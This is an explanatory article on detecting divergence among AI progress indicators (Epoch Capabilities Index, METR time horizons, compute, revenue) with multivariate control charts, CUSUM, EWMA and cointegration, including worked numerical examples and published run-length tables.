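# Multivariate process control and cointegration tests for detecting divergence among AI indicators

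## AI indicators and what it means for them to move together

An AI indicator is a quantity that people measure repeatedly to track artificial intelligence, such as the computing power used to train a model, a score for what the model can do, the price of computing, or the share of workers who use AI. Over the past few years, most of these quantities have risen together while prices have fallen. Two families of statistical tools can detect a divergence, meaning a departure of two or more indicators from the joint behaviour estimated on past data. Multivariate process control, which grew out of factory inspection, compares several measurements at once with their past joint behaviour. Cointegration tests, which come from economics, help to decide whether series that drift over time keep a stable long-run relation.

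A dispute in November 2026 concerned a possible divergence between two AI indicators. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that the research group Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI systems. The other is the length of research task that AI agents complete inside OpenAI, measured by the time a person would need. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* starts from the rule of thumb that a five-point rise in ECI accompanies a doubling of the task length a model manages at 80% success. By that rule, today's models should manage tasks of almost nine hours. Naam puts the real figure inside OpenAI at about 16 minutes, a 33-fold gap, and says the gap grew between June and October.

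The 33-fold gap would be a divergence only if it were growing. A constant gap could arise because the benchmark times come from people new to the task, and an expert in the job works faster. At its recent pace of 14 points a year, the ECI rises 4.7 points in four months, so OpenAI's task length should have nearly doubled from June to October. Naam finds that it grew far more slowly. The evidence for a change is therefore a shortfall of most of one doubling, over five monthly readings.

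The same company's data look different for longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figures were 13% and 35%. Agents in October did better than agents in March did on tasks half as long, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. The ECI trend implies about 1.6 doublings over that period, so these results are compatible with no widening of the gap. When is a gap like this more than noise, and how soon could anyone tell?

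### What the indicators measure

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. Any one benchmark separates models only while their scores lie between the floor and 100%, and models pass through that range quickly. So the method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that scores follow an S-curve. Leaving aside points earned by guessing,

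score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the curve to about 40 benchmarks and 200 models puts all the capabilities on one scale, even for two models with no benchmark in common. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per model is a simplification. It makes divergence harder to detect, because if coding scores rise quickly while other scores stall, the ECI blends the two.

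The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR runs an agent on more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve for the probability of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since agents usually finish much faster than people. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

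Compute, cost and adoption are easier to define, though not always easier to measure. Much of the table below comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026. The company revenue figures, a rough proxy for adoption, come from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026). Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* is the source for the state of the worker surveys.

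| Kind | Example | Latest growth rate | Frequency | Observations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training compute of frontier language models | 5× a year since 2020 | Irregular, one per training run | Depends on which runs qualify | Epoch AI |
| Compute | Total computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× a year since 2024 | Quarterly | At most 15 since the start of 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Capability | Best ECI score so far | 14 points a year since September 2024 | Irregular, one per record-setting model | 18 record dates, March 2023 to June 2026 | Epoch AI |
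| Cost | AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× a year since 2023 | Quarterly | At most 15 since the start of 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Adoption | Revenue of frontier AI companies, without Gemini | 8× a year, annualised, in early 2026 | Yearly growth rates | 3 | Todd |
| Adoption | Workers who say they use generative AI for work | Rising towards 50% in two sets of surveys, falling in a third | Survey waves | No single series | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |

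The ECI count depends on what qualifies as a record. Epoch AI lists 13 record-setters among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and ten among other models. Five of those ten scored below a reasoning model that was already out, which leaves 18 overall records. These records are unevenly spaced. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led for about a year, and the median lead since then has been about seven weeks. Few of these series share dates, and their values can be revised. A correction by METR (2026) cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

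Two indicators can also appear to diverge when both come from the same data. Todd reported that Anthropic's Mythos model looked on trend on Epoch AI's index but about four months ahead of trend on Anthropic's own version, which showed six months of progress in two months. A reader replied that both charts used Anthropic's numbers, converted to Epoch AI's scale in one of them. A joint test of the two lines would then have compared a series with its own conversion.

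### Trackers that show series side by side

Epoch AI's dashboard gives a growth rate for each series but no statistic for the set as a whole. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* analyzes each series in more depth, but still separately. It follows 12 macroeconomic indicators, including productivity growth, real interest rates and capital's share of income. For each indicator, the Lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, simulates later values as if the trend had gone flat after 2010, and compares the actual values with the simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of an economic transformation, and one from the 80th up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. In July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral.

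How surprising that tally is depends partly on how much the indicators overlap. If they were independent and the simulations described all 12 correctly, at least one would reach the strong category by chance 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²), so a single strong reading would mean little. Six or more readings in the mild and strong categories together would occur only about 2% of the time. But the indicators plainly overlap, because three of them concern information equipment or software and a fourth is the capital share itself. If one is high, the others probably are too, which makes six high readings much less surprising. Nobody can calculate how much less without knowing how the indicators vary together. Even a low probability would not prove a recent change, because the Lab deliberately counts the persistence of older trends as evidence.

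### Logarithms, variance and covariance

Most AI series grow by a roughly constant factor, so analysts first take logarithms, which turn that growth into a roughly straight line. Training compute that grows fivefold a year, for example, rises by 0.7 a year in base-10 logarithms. Without this step, the latest few observations would outweigh all the earlier ones. Logarithms also turn ratios into differences. Naam's 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points by the rule of thumb, which is 1.8 years of progress at the current rate. The ECI needs no logarithm because its recent trend is already close to straight.

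A residual is the gap between an observed value and the value a fitted relation predicts. The variance is the average squared deviation from the mean or, for residuals, from the fitted line. Its square root is the standard deviation, which is in the original units. Among Epoch AI's 13 reasoning-model records, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.67 when the line stood at about 141.0, a residual of +1.65, and GPT-5 Pro scored 150.29 against 152.4, a residual of −2.15. The 13 squared residuals sum to 14.7. Dividing by 11 (13 points, less two for the fitted slope and intercept) gives a variance of 1.34 and a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The line rises 1.2 points a month, so record-setting models tend to land about a month's progress above or below it, which is a tight fit.

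It is probably too tight, because each score is an estimate. When Epoch AI allows for errors in the scores and in the line, its 90% range for a new record in June 2026 is 158.9 to 166.9, or from about three points below the trend line to five above.

Covariance extends variance to two series. Take two invented indicators, A and B, whose deviations from trend over five quarters are

- A: 1, −1, 2, −2, 0
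- B: 2, −1, 1, −2, 0

To get the covariance, we multiply the two series' deviations in each quarter, add the products and divide by four (one less than the number of quarters). The result is 9/4, or 2.25. Each series has a variance of 2.5. The correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and here it equals 0.9.

Suppose A is +1.5 and B is −1.5 in the sixth quarter. Both values lie within one standard deviation (1.58) of zero, so anyone who watched the series separately would see an ordinary quarter. But the difference A − B has a variance of 2.5 + 2.5 − 2 × 2.25 = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so a difference of 3 is more than four standard deviations from zero.

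### Shocks that fade and shocks that stay

Covariances estimated on the past are of use later only if the past resembles the future in some definite way. A series is stationary when its mean, variance and autocorrelation (its correlation with its own earlier values) do not change over time. A simple model shows what is at stake:

xₜ = φ xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Each value is φ times the previous one plus a new shock e. With φ = 0.5, a shock shrinks to a sixteenth of its size after four steps, and the series is stationary. With φ = 1, the shock never fades, and the series is a random walk, which has a unit root. Its variance grows with every step, so its typical distance from the start is four times as large after 16 steps as after one.

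o1 came out 1.65 points above the trend line. If the series is trend-stationary, that lead was temporary and later releases should fall back toward the line. If the series has a unit root, the whole path of progress moved up permanently, and being above trend is no reason to expect a return. The next record, Gemini 2.5 Pro, landed 0.4 points below the line, which looks like the lead fading, but thirteen observations are too few to settle the question.

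### Three senses of moving together

People who say that AI indicators move together may mean that their short-run deviations are correlated. For example, when chip sales are above trend, so is spending, and both fall back in the same quarters. The invented example uses this meaning. The Mahalanobis distance tests whether a new set of readings fits that pattern by measuring its distance from the mean, scaled by the variances and correlations of the variables. Hotelling's T-squared is the square of this distance, with the mean and covariance estimated from data. The CUSUM, a running sum of deviations, and the EWMA, an average that weights recent observations more heavily, are used to detect small departures that persist. Separate tests check whether the correlations have changed.

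More often people mean that the indicators share a trend, as compute, capability and revenue have all risen steadily. That is weak evidence of a link, since any two growing series will be highly correlated over the same years. An analyst can test whether a growth rate has changed by testing for a structural break, a lasting change in the parameters of a trend or a relation. Epoch AI dates such a break in the ECI to April 2024. A sudden change of direction is easier to see but harder to interpret. Todd describes a cost of computing that had been falling about 30% a year and then rose 30% in four months. On the old path it would have fallen about 11% in that time, so it ended some 46% above that path. Todd asks whether the rise is a blip.

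In the strictest sense, indicators move together when they keep returning to a stable relation. Two series are cointegrated if each has a unit root but some weighted combination of them is stationary. Each series can drift indefinitely, but departures from the relation between them are temporary. Cointegration tests check past data for such a combination, and monitoring its residuals shows whether the relation still holds as new data arrive.

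One would expect training compute to move together with spending and chip performance per dollar, because the compute in a training run is roughly the money spent multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. On Epoch AI's dashboard, training costs grow 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49×. Together they imply growth of 5.2× a year, close to the 5× measured for training compute, although the underlying trends do not all cover the same years. This match does not establish cointegration, which would also require the gap to close after a year in which compute grew faster than the product of the other two. Growth rates alone cannot show whether that happens.

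### False alarms and delay

The method for raising an alarm dates from 1924, when Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Western Electric, wanted to detect faults in the manufacture of telephone equipment without having engineers investigate every random fluctuation. He plotted measurements in time order and drew limits around the average, conventionally three standard deviations on each side. He attributed variation within the limits to chance and treated a point outside them as a reason to look for a cause.

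A control chart of this kind needs two periods of data. In the calibration period (Phase I), the analyst estimates normal behaviour and sets the control limit, the value beyond which the chart raises an alarm. In the monitoring period (Phase II), the analyst checks each new observation against that limit as it arrives. If the calibration period already contains the change, the estimate of normal behaviour will include it. OpenAI's monthly figures for task length begin in January 2026, so a test for a change from June would have at most five earlier readings for calibration.

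Wider control limits produce fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real change. The usual measure of this tradeoff is the average run length, the expected number of observations until an alarm. If observations are independent and normally distributed, with known limits three standard deviations from the mean, 0.27% of points fall outside by chance, which gives one false alarm every 370 observations on average. If the mean then jumps by two standard deviations, 16% of points fall outside, and an alarm takes about six observations on average. After a jump of one standard deviation, it takes about 44.

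A factory may collect 44 measurements in a morning, but ECI records have arrived only about every 53 days since September 2024. At that pace, a permanent jump of one standard deviation, worth about a month's progress, would go unflagged for about 44 records on average, or more than six years. A jump of two standard deviations would go unflagged for about 11 months. The same limits would produce one false alarm in about 54 years, far fewer than anyone tracking AI needs. Tighter limits would catch jumps sooner but produce more false alarms.

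A change of pace is easier to detect than a jump because its effect accumulates. In simulations, Ho and colleagues reliably detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. This is plausible given the ECI figures, since a doubled pace adds 1.2 points a month beyond the existing trend and reaches three standard deviations of the scatter in about three months. The same excess would take a little over four months to reach the upper edge of Epoch AI's wider 90% range, and it would be visible only if a record-setting model came out at the right time. The simulations also assume one clean breakpoint in one series, whereas Ho and colleagues note that a real acceleration might be gradual.

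## Mahalanobis distance and Hotelling's T-squared

Indicators A and B in the earlier example looked ordinary one at a time, and only their difference was unusual. With two indicators it is easy to think of checking the difference. With five there are ten pairs, and the unusual combination may involve three or more indicators at once. The Mahalanobis distance covers every combination in a single number. Its square is

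D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of new readings, μ is the list of their normal means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, does for several indicators what dividing by the variance does for one. D² is the square of the largest number of standard deviations by which any weighted combination of the indicators differs from its normal mean. For A and B, that combination is the difference, so D² is 3²/0.5, or 18.

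### An ellipse in place of a box

Take two standardised indicators, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and let their correlation be 0.8. The formula becomes

D² = (x² − 1.6xy + y²) / 0.36

For the reading (2, 2), this gives (4 − 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 4.44, and for (1.5, −1.5) it gives (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25)/0.36 = 22.5. If the readings follow a normal distribution with known mean and covariance, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, and for two indicators it exceeds 9.21 only 1% of the time. With 9.21 as the alarm limit, (1.5, −1.5) raises an alarm and (2, 2) does not, although both values in (1.5, −1.5) are closer to their means. When the indicators are behaving as usual, a reading at least as distant as (2, 2) occurs about once in nine readings, and one at least as distant as (1.5, −1.5) about once in 77,000.

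All readings with the same D² lie on an ellipse stretched along the line where the two indicators rise and fall together. At the 1% limit, both indicators can be 2.88 standard deviations above their means without an alarm. If one is above its mean and the other is below by the same amount, the limit is only 0.96 standard deviations. Separate 1% limits for each indicator form a box with sides at ±2.58. This box contains both example points, so two separate charts would not detect the divergence.

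An equal-weight average does even worse. At (1.5, −1.5) the average is exactly zero, its most typical value, while at (2, 2) it is 2.1 standard deviations above normal. Averaging AI indicators into an index cancels out divergences in this way, which is the main argument for a joint statistic.

Real measurements can behave like the example. A textbook chapter, *Multivariate Control Charts*, analyses 20 groups of four readings on two quality characteristics with a correlation of about 0.92. Groups 10 and 20 fall outside the ellipse, although neither characteristic is unusual on its own in either group. Separate charts also produce more false alarms. By the chapter's formula, five independent charts with three-standard-deviation limits would together produce a false alarm about every 74 readings, compared with every 370 for a single chart. Widening the limits fixes this but makes real changes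 harder to detect.

The joint statistic D² detects divergence between the two indicators sooner than separate charts do, but it detects common movements later. Suppose that one indicator rises by one standard deviation and stays there, while the other does not move. With a 1% limit and known parameters, D² raises an alarm after about eight readings on average, while a separate chart of the indicator that moved takes about 17. In quarterly data, that is two years against more than four. If both indicators rise by one standard deviation, D² takes about 22 readings, longer than either separate chart would.

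D² still detects large common movements. The reading (3, 3) gives a D² of 10 and an alarm, though the two indicators agree perfectly. An analyst can distinguish such cases from divergences by recalculating D² with the covariances set to zero, so that it measures only the size of the deviations. This gives 18 for (3, 3) and 4.5 for (1.5, −1.5), and dividing the full D² by these values gives ratios of 0.56 and 5. An alarm with a ratio well above one indicates a divergence, because the combination of deviations is more unusual than their sizes alone.

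### From calibration data to a control limit

To apply this to AI series, the analyst takes logarithms of those that grow exponentially, fits a straight line to each series over the calibration period, and estimates the mean and covariance matrix from the residuals. When a new quarter's figures arrive, the analyst extends the lines, subtracts them from the new values and puts the results into the formula. Because the mean and covariance are now estimates, the squared distance is called Hotelling's T-squared, after the statistician Harold Hotelling, who applied it to quality control in 1947. The analyst then compares T-squared with a control limit.

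The chi-squared limit of 9.21 is too low for this purpose, since estimates from a short history are themselves uncertain. For p indicators and m calibration readings, the correct limit for a new reading is

p(m + 1)(m − 1) / (m(m − p)) × F(p, m − p)

where F(p, m − p) is the value that the F distribution, which describes ratios of estimated variances, exceeds with the chosen probability. At 1%, the limits are:

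| Calibration readings | 1 indicator | 2 indicators | 3 indicators | 5 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.6 | 21.4 | 35.9 | 109 |
| 15 | 9.5 | 15.4 | 22.2 | 42 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 18.3 | 30 |
| 50 | 7.3 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 19 |
| Known parameters | 6.6 | 9.2 | 11.3 | 15.1 |

If the estimated correlation is 0.8, the reading (1.5, −1.5) still raises an alarm with 20 calibration readings, and only just raises one with ten. With nine, the limit is 24.2 and the reading doesn't exceed it. Indicators A and B had only five quarters of history, so their limit is 99. Their T-squared of 18 looked like a gap of more than four standard deviations, but normal behaviour would produce a value that large about one time in ten.

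Removing a trend raises the limits again. The formula assumes a constant normal level, but a fitted line also has a slope, and any error in the slope causes a larger error in the predicted level the further the analyst extends the line. With two indicators and ten quarters of calibration data, the standard regression formulas raise the limit from 21.4 to 32 for the next quarter and to about 80 for the tenth quarter after calibration. An analyst who removes a trend but uses the ordinary limit will get too many false alarms, and the problem worsens each quarter. Refitting the line as data arrive would slow the rise in the limit, but the line would start to fit any real change as if it were part of the trend.

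The calibration data also need checking, but against a different limit, because a calibration chart takes its limits from the same data that it plots, while later readings are independent of those data (JMP, 2018). An outlier in the calibration period pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the covariance, which lowers its own T-squared. With ten readings, no calibration point can have a T-squared above 8.1, however extreme it is. The 1% limit for a single calibration point is 5.9 for two indicators, and the limit of 21.4 for later readings would never detect an outlier in the calibration data.

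Screening can also remove too many groups. After removing groups 10 and 20, *Multivariate Control Charts* finds group 6 outside the new limit and removes it as well. The estimated correlation rises from 0.92 to 0.95, which makes the ellipse narrower for every later reading. In a factory, an engineer can look for a physical cause before discarding a group. With 15 quarters of AI data, removing three would discard a fifth of the history, and the removed quarters might be ordinary.

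### Why a wide panel with a short history rarely raises an alarm

A T-squared chart that combines too many AI indicators can give false alarms when there is little data. Five indicators require estimates of five means, five variances and ten covariances, so ten quarters of data provide 50 numbers from which to estimate 20. With so little data, some combination of the indicators will by chance have hardly varied. T-squared divides by the estimated variance of that combination, which is close to zero, so an ordinary new reading looks extreme.

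In this case, the average T-squared of an ordinary reading is 16.5, already above the limit of 15.1 that would apply if the parameters were known. About a third of ordinary readings would exceed that limit. Bringing false alarms back to 1% requires raising the limit to 109, and most real divergences fall below that. If the means shift by a Mahalanobis distance of five, a very large change, a five-indicator chart with known parameters has a 94% chance of flagging the next reading. With ten calibration readings, the chance drops to about 23%. If there are no more readings than indicators, the covariance matrix has no inverse and the analyst cannot calculate T-squared.

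More history would solve the problem, but AI series are far shorter than statisticians recommend. *Multivariate Control Charts* advises at least 25 groups of readings for a single variable and more for several. In *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Hotelling T² Control Chart*, Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2015) simulated charts for two variables. They came fairly close to the intended average run length of 370 with 500 calibration readings, but needed at least 1,000, or 250 years of quarterly data, to reach it. A chart uses the same estimates for all later readings, so an unlucky calibration affects every one of them.

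Using fewer indicators helps more. If the shift of five shows up fully in two indicators, a chart of those two has a 73% chance of flagging the next reading after ten calibration readings, against 23% for a chart of all five. An analyst can also monitor a single gap, such as the difference between two standardised indicators, which lowers the limit after ten readings to 11.6. For A and B, testing only the difference cuts the probability of a gap that large under normal behaviour from about 10% to just under 2%. But the analyst has to choose the gap before looking at the new data. T-squared already measures the most unusual combination of the indicators, so the lower limit isn't valid for a gap picked afterwards because it was the most striking. A chart of one gap also misses any change that doesn't alter that gap.

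Shrinkage keeps all the indicators and modifies the covariance matrix instead. The analyst takes a weighted average of the estimated matrix and a simpler target, often one with no correlations. This ensures that the matrix has an inverse and removes the combinations that seem to have almost no variance, but it also weakens the correlations needed to detect divergence. In the two-indicator example, shrinking halfway towards zero correlation reduces 0.8 to 0.4. T-squared for (1.5, −1.5) falls from 22.5 to 7.5, while for (2, 2) it rises from 4.4 to 5.7. The divergence no longer raises an alarm, even with the 1% limit recalculated for the new matrix (about 8.9).

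A shrinkage target in which all pairs share the same positive correlation would do less damage if the indicators do move together. The F formula does not apply after shrinkage, though, so the analyst must find the control limit by simulation, which requires assuming a true covariance. For AI data, I think of shrinkage as a way to use prior beliefs about which indicators belong together, but it cannot replace evidence that they do.

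### When successive readings are correlated

T-squared limits also assume that each reading is independent of the last, which AI series rarely satisfy. A chip shortage that holds back one quarter's sales will probably affect the next quarter's too. Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (2025), in *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T² chart when monitoring multivariate time series observations*, simulated pairs of series in which each value depends partly on the previous values of both. They varied the dependence of each series on its own past from 0 to 0.7, and on the other's past from 0 to 0.3. With a control limit of 11.827, the average run length before a false alarm was 370 readings when the readings were independent, and it fell sharply as the dependence grew.

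This is probably because shocks carry over from one reading to the next and add up. If each value keeps 0.7 of the previous one, the variance of the series is 1/(1 − 0.49), or 1.96 times that of the individual shocks. By the chi-squared formula, an analyst who calibrates the chart on the variance of the shocks will get a false alarm about every 20 readings instead of every 370.

Whether this happens in practice depends on how the analyst estimates the covariance. Vanhatalo and Kulahci compared the ordinary sample covariance with an estimate based on the differences between successive readings, which some statisticians recommend for detecting lasting shifts. They used 500 calibration readings and set the correlation between the two series' shocks to 0.9. They tested two patterns of dependence. In the weaker one, each series depended on its own previous value with a coefficient of 0.25, and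 one also depended on the other's previous value with a coefficient of 0.25. In the stronger one, each series depended on its own previous value with a coefficient of 0.2 and on the other's with a coefficient of 0.5. The table gives average run lengths, with shifts measured in standard deviations.

| Dependence | Chart | No shift | Shift of 1 in the first series only | Shift of 1 in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
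| Weaker | Original data, ordinary covariance | 429 | 9 | 81 |
| Weaker | Original data, successive differences | 46 | 4 | 15 |
| Weaker | Residuals of a time-series model, ordinary covariance | 410 | 9 | 116 |
| Stronger | Original data, ordinary covariance | 423 | 2 | 97 |
| Stronger | Original data, successive differences | 21 | 3 | 9 |
| Stronger | Residuals of a time-series model, ordinary covariance | 391 | 2 | 240 |

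With positive autocorrelation, successive readings lie close together, so estimates based on their differences understate the variance and cause more false alarms. The ordinary covariance gives slightly fewer false alarms than intended. It is therefore the safer choice for AI series that tend to stay above or below trend for a while, provided the calibration period is long enough to contain several such swings, which ten quarters may not be.

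The results in the table also match the geometry. The chart detects a divergence between the two series within nine readings, but it needs at least 81 to detect a shift of both series together on the original data with the ordinary covariance.

Residual charts, a common remedy for autocorrelation, monitor the errors of a model that predicts each reading from the previous ones. Vanhatalo and Kulahci find that these charts perform best overall, whereas Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues find that charts of the original data, with limits adjusted for the autocorrelation, detect shifts sooner in every case. In one case with strong dependence, charts of the original data take an average of 95 readings to detect the shift, and residual charts take 228. But Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues shift all the series by equal amounts, and Vanhatalo and Kulahci also find residual charts weak for such shifts. Vanhatalo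 and Kulahci's results are more relevant to a divergence, in which one series moves and the other does not, and they generally favour residual charts.

Residual charts may also take a long time to detect a lasting shift if they miss it at the first reading. When each value carries over 0.7 of the previous one, a lasting shift of one unit produces a prediction error of one unit at first and only 0.3 afterwards, because the model then predicts from the shifted values.

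Both studies also assume that the analyst knows the time-series model exactly. For five indicators, a model that uses only the previous quarter has 25 coefficients, five constants and 15 variances and covariances. Ten or fifteen quarters are too few to estimate these 45 numbers reliably. Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues removed most of the autocorrelation from a chemical process by averaging 100 successive readings in groups of five, but the same procedure would reduce 15 quarters to three points.

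### Finding the indicator behind an alarm

T-squared is a single number, so an alarm does not reveal which indicator moved. The Mason-Young-Tracy decomposition, which takes its name from three statisticians, splits it into parts that have a meaning. For two indicators,

T² = T²(first) + T²(second, given first)

The stand-alone term is the squared deviation of the first indicator from its mean, measured in standard deviations. The conditional term is the squared gap between the second indicator and the value predicted from the first, divided by the variance left after the prediction. At (1.5, −1.5), the stand-alone term is 2.25. With a correlation of 0.8, the predicted value of the second indicator is 1.2, so the gap is 2.7. The remaining variance is 0.36, which makes the conditional term 2.7²/0.36 = 20.25. The terms add up to 22.5, and nearly all of it comes from the second indicator's departure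 from its predicted value. At (2, 2), the terms are 4 and 0.44, because both indicators are high but the second is close to its predicted value.

*Multivariate Control Charts* (BPI Consulting, 2019) gives an example with 20 batches of adhesive. Batch 13 has a pH of 8.20 and a viscosity of 3.11, both within the limits of their own charts, but its T-squared is 13.75 against a limit of 12.6. Removing pH from the calculation lowers T-squared by 9.34, the conditional term for pH, and leaves 4.41, the stand-alone term for viscosity. Removing viscosity instead lowers it by 13.51, the conditional term for viscosity, and leaves 0.24, the stand-alone term for pH. BPI Consulting estimates the covariance from successive differences, but the ordinary covariance also triggers the alarm, with a T-squared of 13.6 against a limit of about 9.0.

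Both conditional terms are large, which shows that the relation between pH and viscosity broke down in this batch but not which variable was responsible. A pH of 8.20 predicts a viscosity of about 5.3, far above the actual 3.11. BPI Consulting concludes that viscosity appears to be responsible, because removing it changes T-squared more than removing pH does. Viscosity is the more plausible cause because it was also 2.1 standard deviations below its own mean, but only someone who inspected the batch could confirm this.

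The same ambiguity would arise with AI indicators. In the dispute over OpenAI's task lengths, a decomposition could show that task length is short for the current ECI, which is equivalent to ECI being high for the current task length. The calculation can't show which of the two has departed from its usual course. Larger panels also have many more terms to test, because each indicator has one conditional term for every possible set of other indicators. A panel of five has 80 distinct terms, and if an analyst tests all of them at 1%, some will probably look significant by chance. It is better to start with the stand-alone terms and the pairs, and to test larger sets only if those don't explain the alarm.

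### The turbulence index in finance

Investors have used the same statistic to detect unusual behaviour in markets. Kritzman and Li (2010), in *Skulls, Financial Turbulence, and Risk Management*, adapted a formula that P. C. Mahalanobis developed in 1927 to analyse human skulls. They replaced the skull measurements with returns on a set of assets and compared each period's returns with their historical means and covariances. The resulting measure, which they called financial turbulence, rises when prices make extreme moves, when assets that normally move together move apart, and when assets that normally move independently begin to move together.

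According to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect (2020), Kritzman and Li found that turbulence is highly persistent and that risky assets earned substantially lower returns in turbulent periods than in calm ones, whatever the source of the turbulence. The turbulence index matched well-known episodes of market stress. Alpha Architect reports that investors could have improved some risky strategies by using the index to adjust their exposure, though these gains are hypothetical.

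Because turbulence persists, the index is useful even though it cannot forecast the first shock. An investor who reduces risk after the first turbulent reading can still avoid part of what follows. But persistence also makes five alarms in a row much weaker evidence than five independent ones, and the same would hold for AI indicators that stay off trend for several quarters.

Financial data have two advantages that AI indicators lack. A year of daily returns provides about 250 readings, which would take more than 60 years to collect from quarterly AI series. Kritzman and Li could also compare their index with crises that were already widely recognised, while there is no agreed list of past divergences among AI indicators against which to test a chart. The formula counts a rise as much as a fall of the same size, so the lower returns in turbulent periods reflect how markets behave. An alarm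 from AI indicators would not by itself show whether progress had sped up or slowed down.

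## CUSUM and EWMA charts for slow drift

A T-squared chart uses only the latest reading, so five slightly odd quarters in a row count for no more than one. Many changes in AI indicators would probably produce such a run, for example when a growth rate slips by a tenth or a gap widens over a year.

If the mean of a residual rises permanently by one standard deviation, a single reading has only a 2.3% chance of crossing a limit set three standard deviations above the old mean. But 84% of readings now lie above the old mean, and a chart that tests each point alone does not use this information. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example of seven random readings from a process with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, followed by eight from a process with a mean of 56.6. None of the 15 readings crosses the three-standard-deviation limits, although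 the last eight are all above 50.

### Page's running sum

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the deviations instead. His one-sided CUSUM is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the latest residual in standard deviations, k is an allowance the analyst subtracts from every reading, and S starts at zero. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance keeps ordinary noise from accumulating, and the floor at zero keeps S from going negative during a long quiet spell, which would delay detection of a later rise. A second sum with the sign of z reversed detects falls, and the two sums make a two-sided CUSUM.

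The best k is half the shift the analyst wants to detect. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, this choice detects that shift with the shortest delay among all charts with the same run length between false alarms. The common default of 0.5 therefore targets a shift of one standard deviation.

With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a residual that stays at 1 raises the sum by 0.5 at each observation. The sum reaches 4.0 at the eighth observation, which does not exceed h, and triggers the alarm at the ninth. A residual that stays at 0.4, below k, never raises the sum.

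On the textbook's random data, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 raises an alarm at the twelfth reading, five readings into the shift. With h = 4, the alarm would have come two readings earlier. Analysts often date a change from the last time the sum stood at zero, but this date can be wrong by several readings. In the example, the sum leaves zero at the second reading and the shift comes at the eighth. In quarterly data, that error would put the start of a divergence 18 months too early.

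On the ECI, a CUSUM would detect a slow drift sooner than a three-standard-deviation limit. ECI records arrive about every 53 days and scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If progress became 10% faster, each new record would land about 0.18 standard deviations further above the old trend line than the one before. Without random scatter, a CUSUM with h = 4 would raise an alarm at the tenth record, after about 17 months, and a three-standard-deviation limit would do so at the eighteenth, after two years and seven months. Scatter would usually make both alarms come earlier. If progress doubled in speed, both charts would raise an alarm at the second record.

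The dispute over OpenAI's task lengths rests on five monthly readings. A CUSUM with h = 4 raises an alarm within five readings only if they average more than 1.3 standard deviations below their expected values. There are at most five earlier readings from which to estimate that standard deviation, too few to tell with much confidence whether the shortfall is that large.

### The weighted average

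The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) has memory of a different kind:

Z(t) = λz(t) + (1 − λ)Z(t−1)

With λ = 0.2, the latest reading has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the next 0.128, and so on. A small λ makes the chart behave like a CUSUM, and λ = 1 turns it back into Shewhart's chart of single points. The chart raises an alarm when Z moves further from zero than

L × √( λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ] )

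The square root is the standard deviation of Z after t readings, and the analyst chooses L to set the run length between false alarms. On the same random data, an EWMA with λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938 raises an alarm three readings after the shift, two readings earlier than the CUSUM with h = 5. The earlier alarm was luck, because the two charts have almost identical average run lengths.

### Run lengths and calendar time

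The table gives average run lengths, measured in readings, for a lasting shift. The figures for h = 4 come from SAS, a statistical software company, and the others from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. Both CUSUMs are two-sided with k = 0.5.

| Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart, limits at 3 | CUSUM, h = 4 | CUSUM, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 168 | 465 | 465 |
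| 0.5 | 155 | 26.6 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

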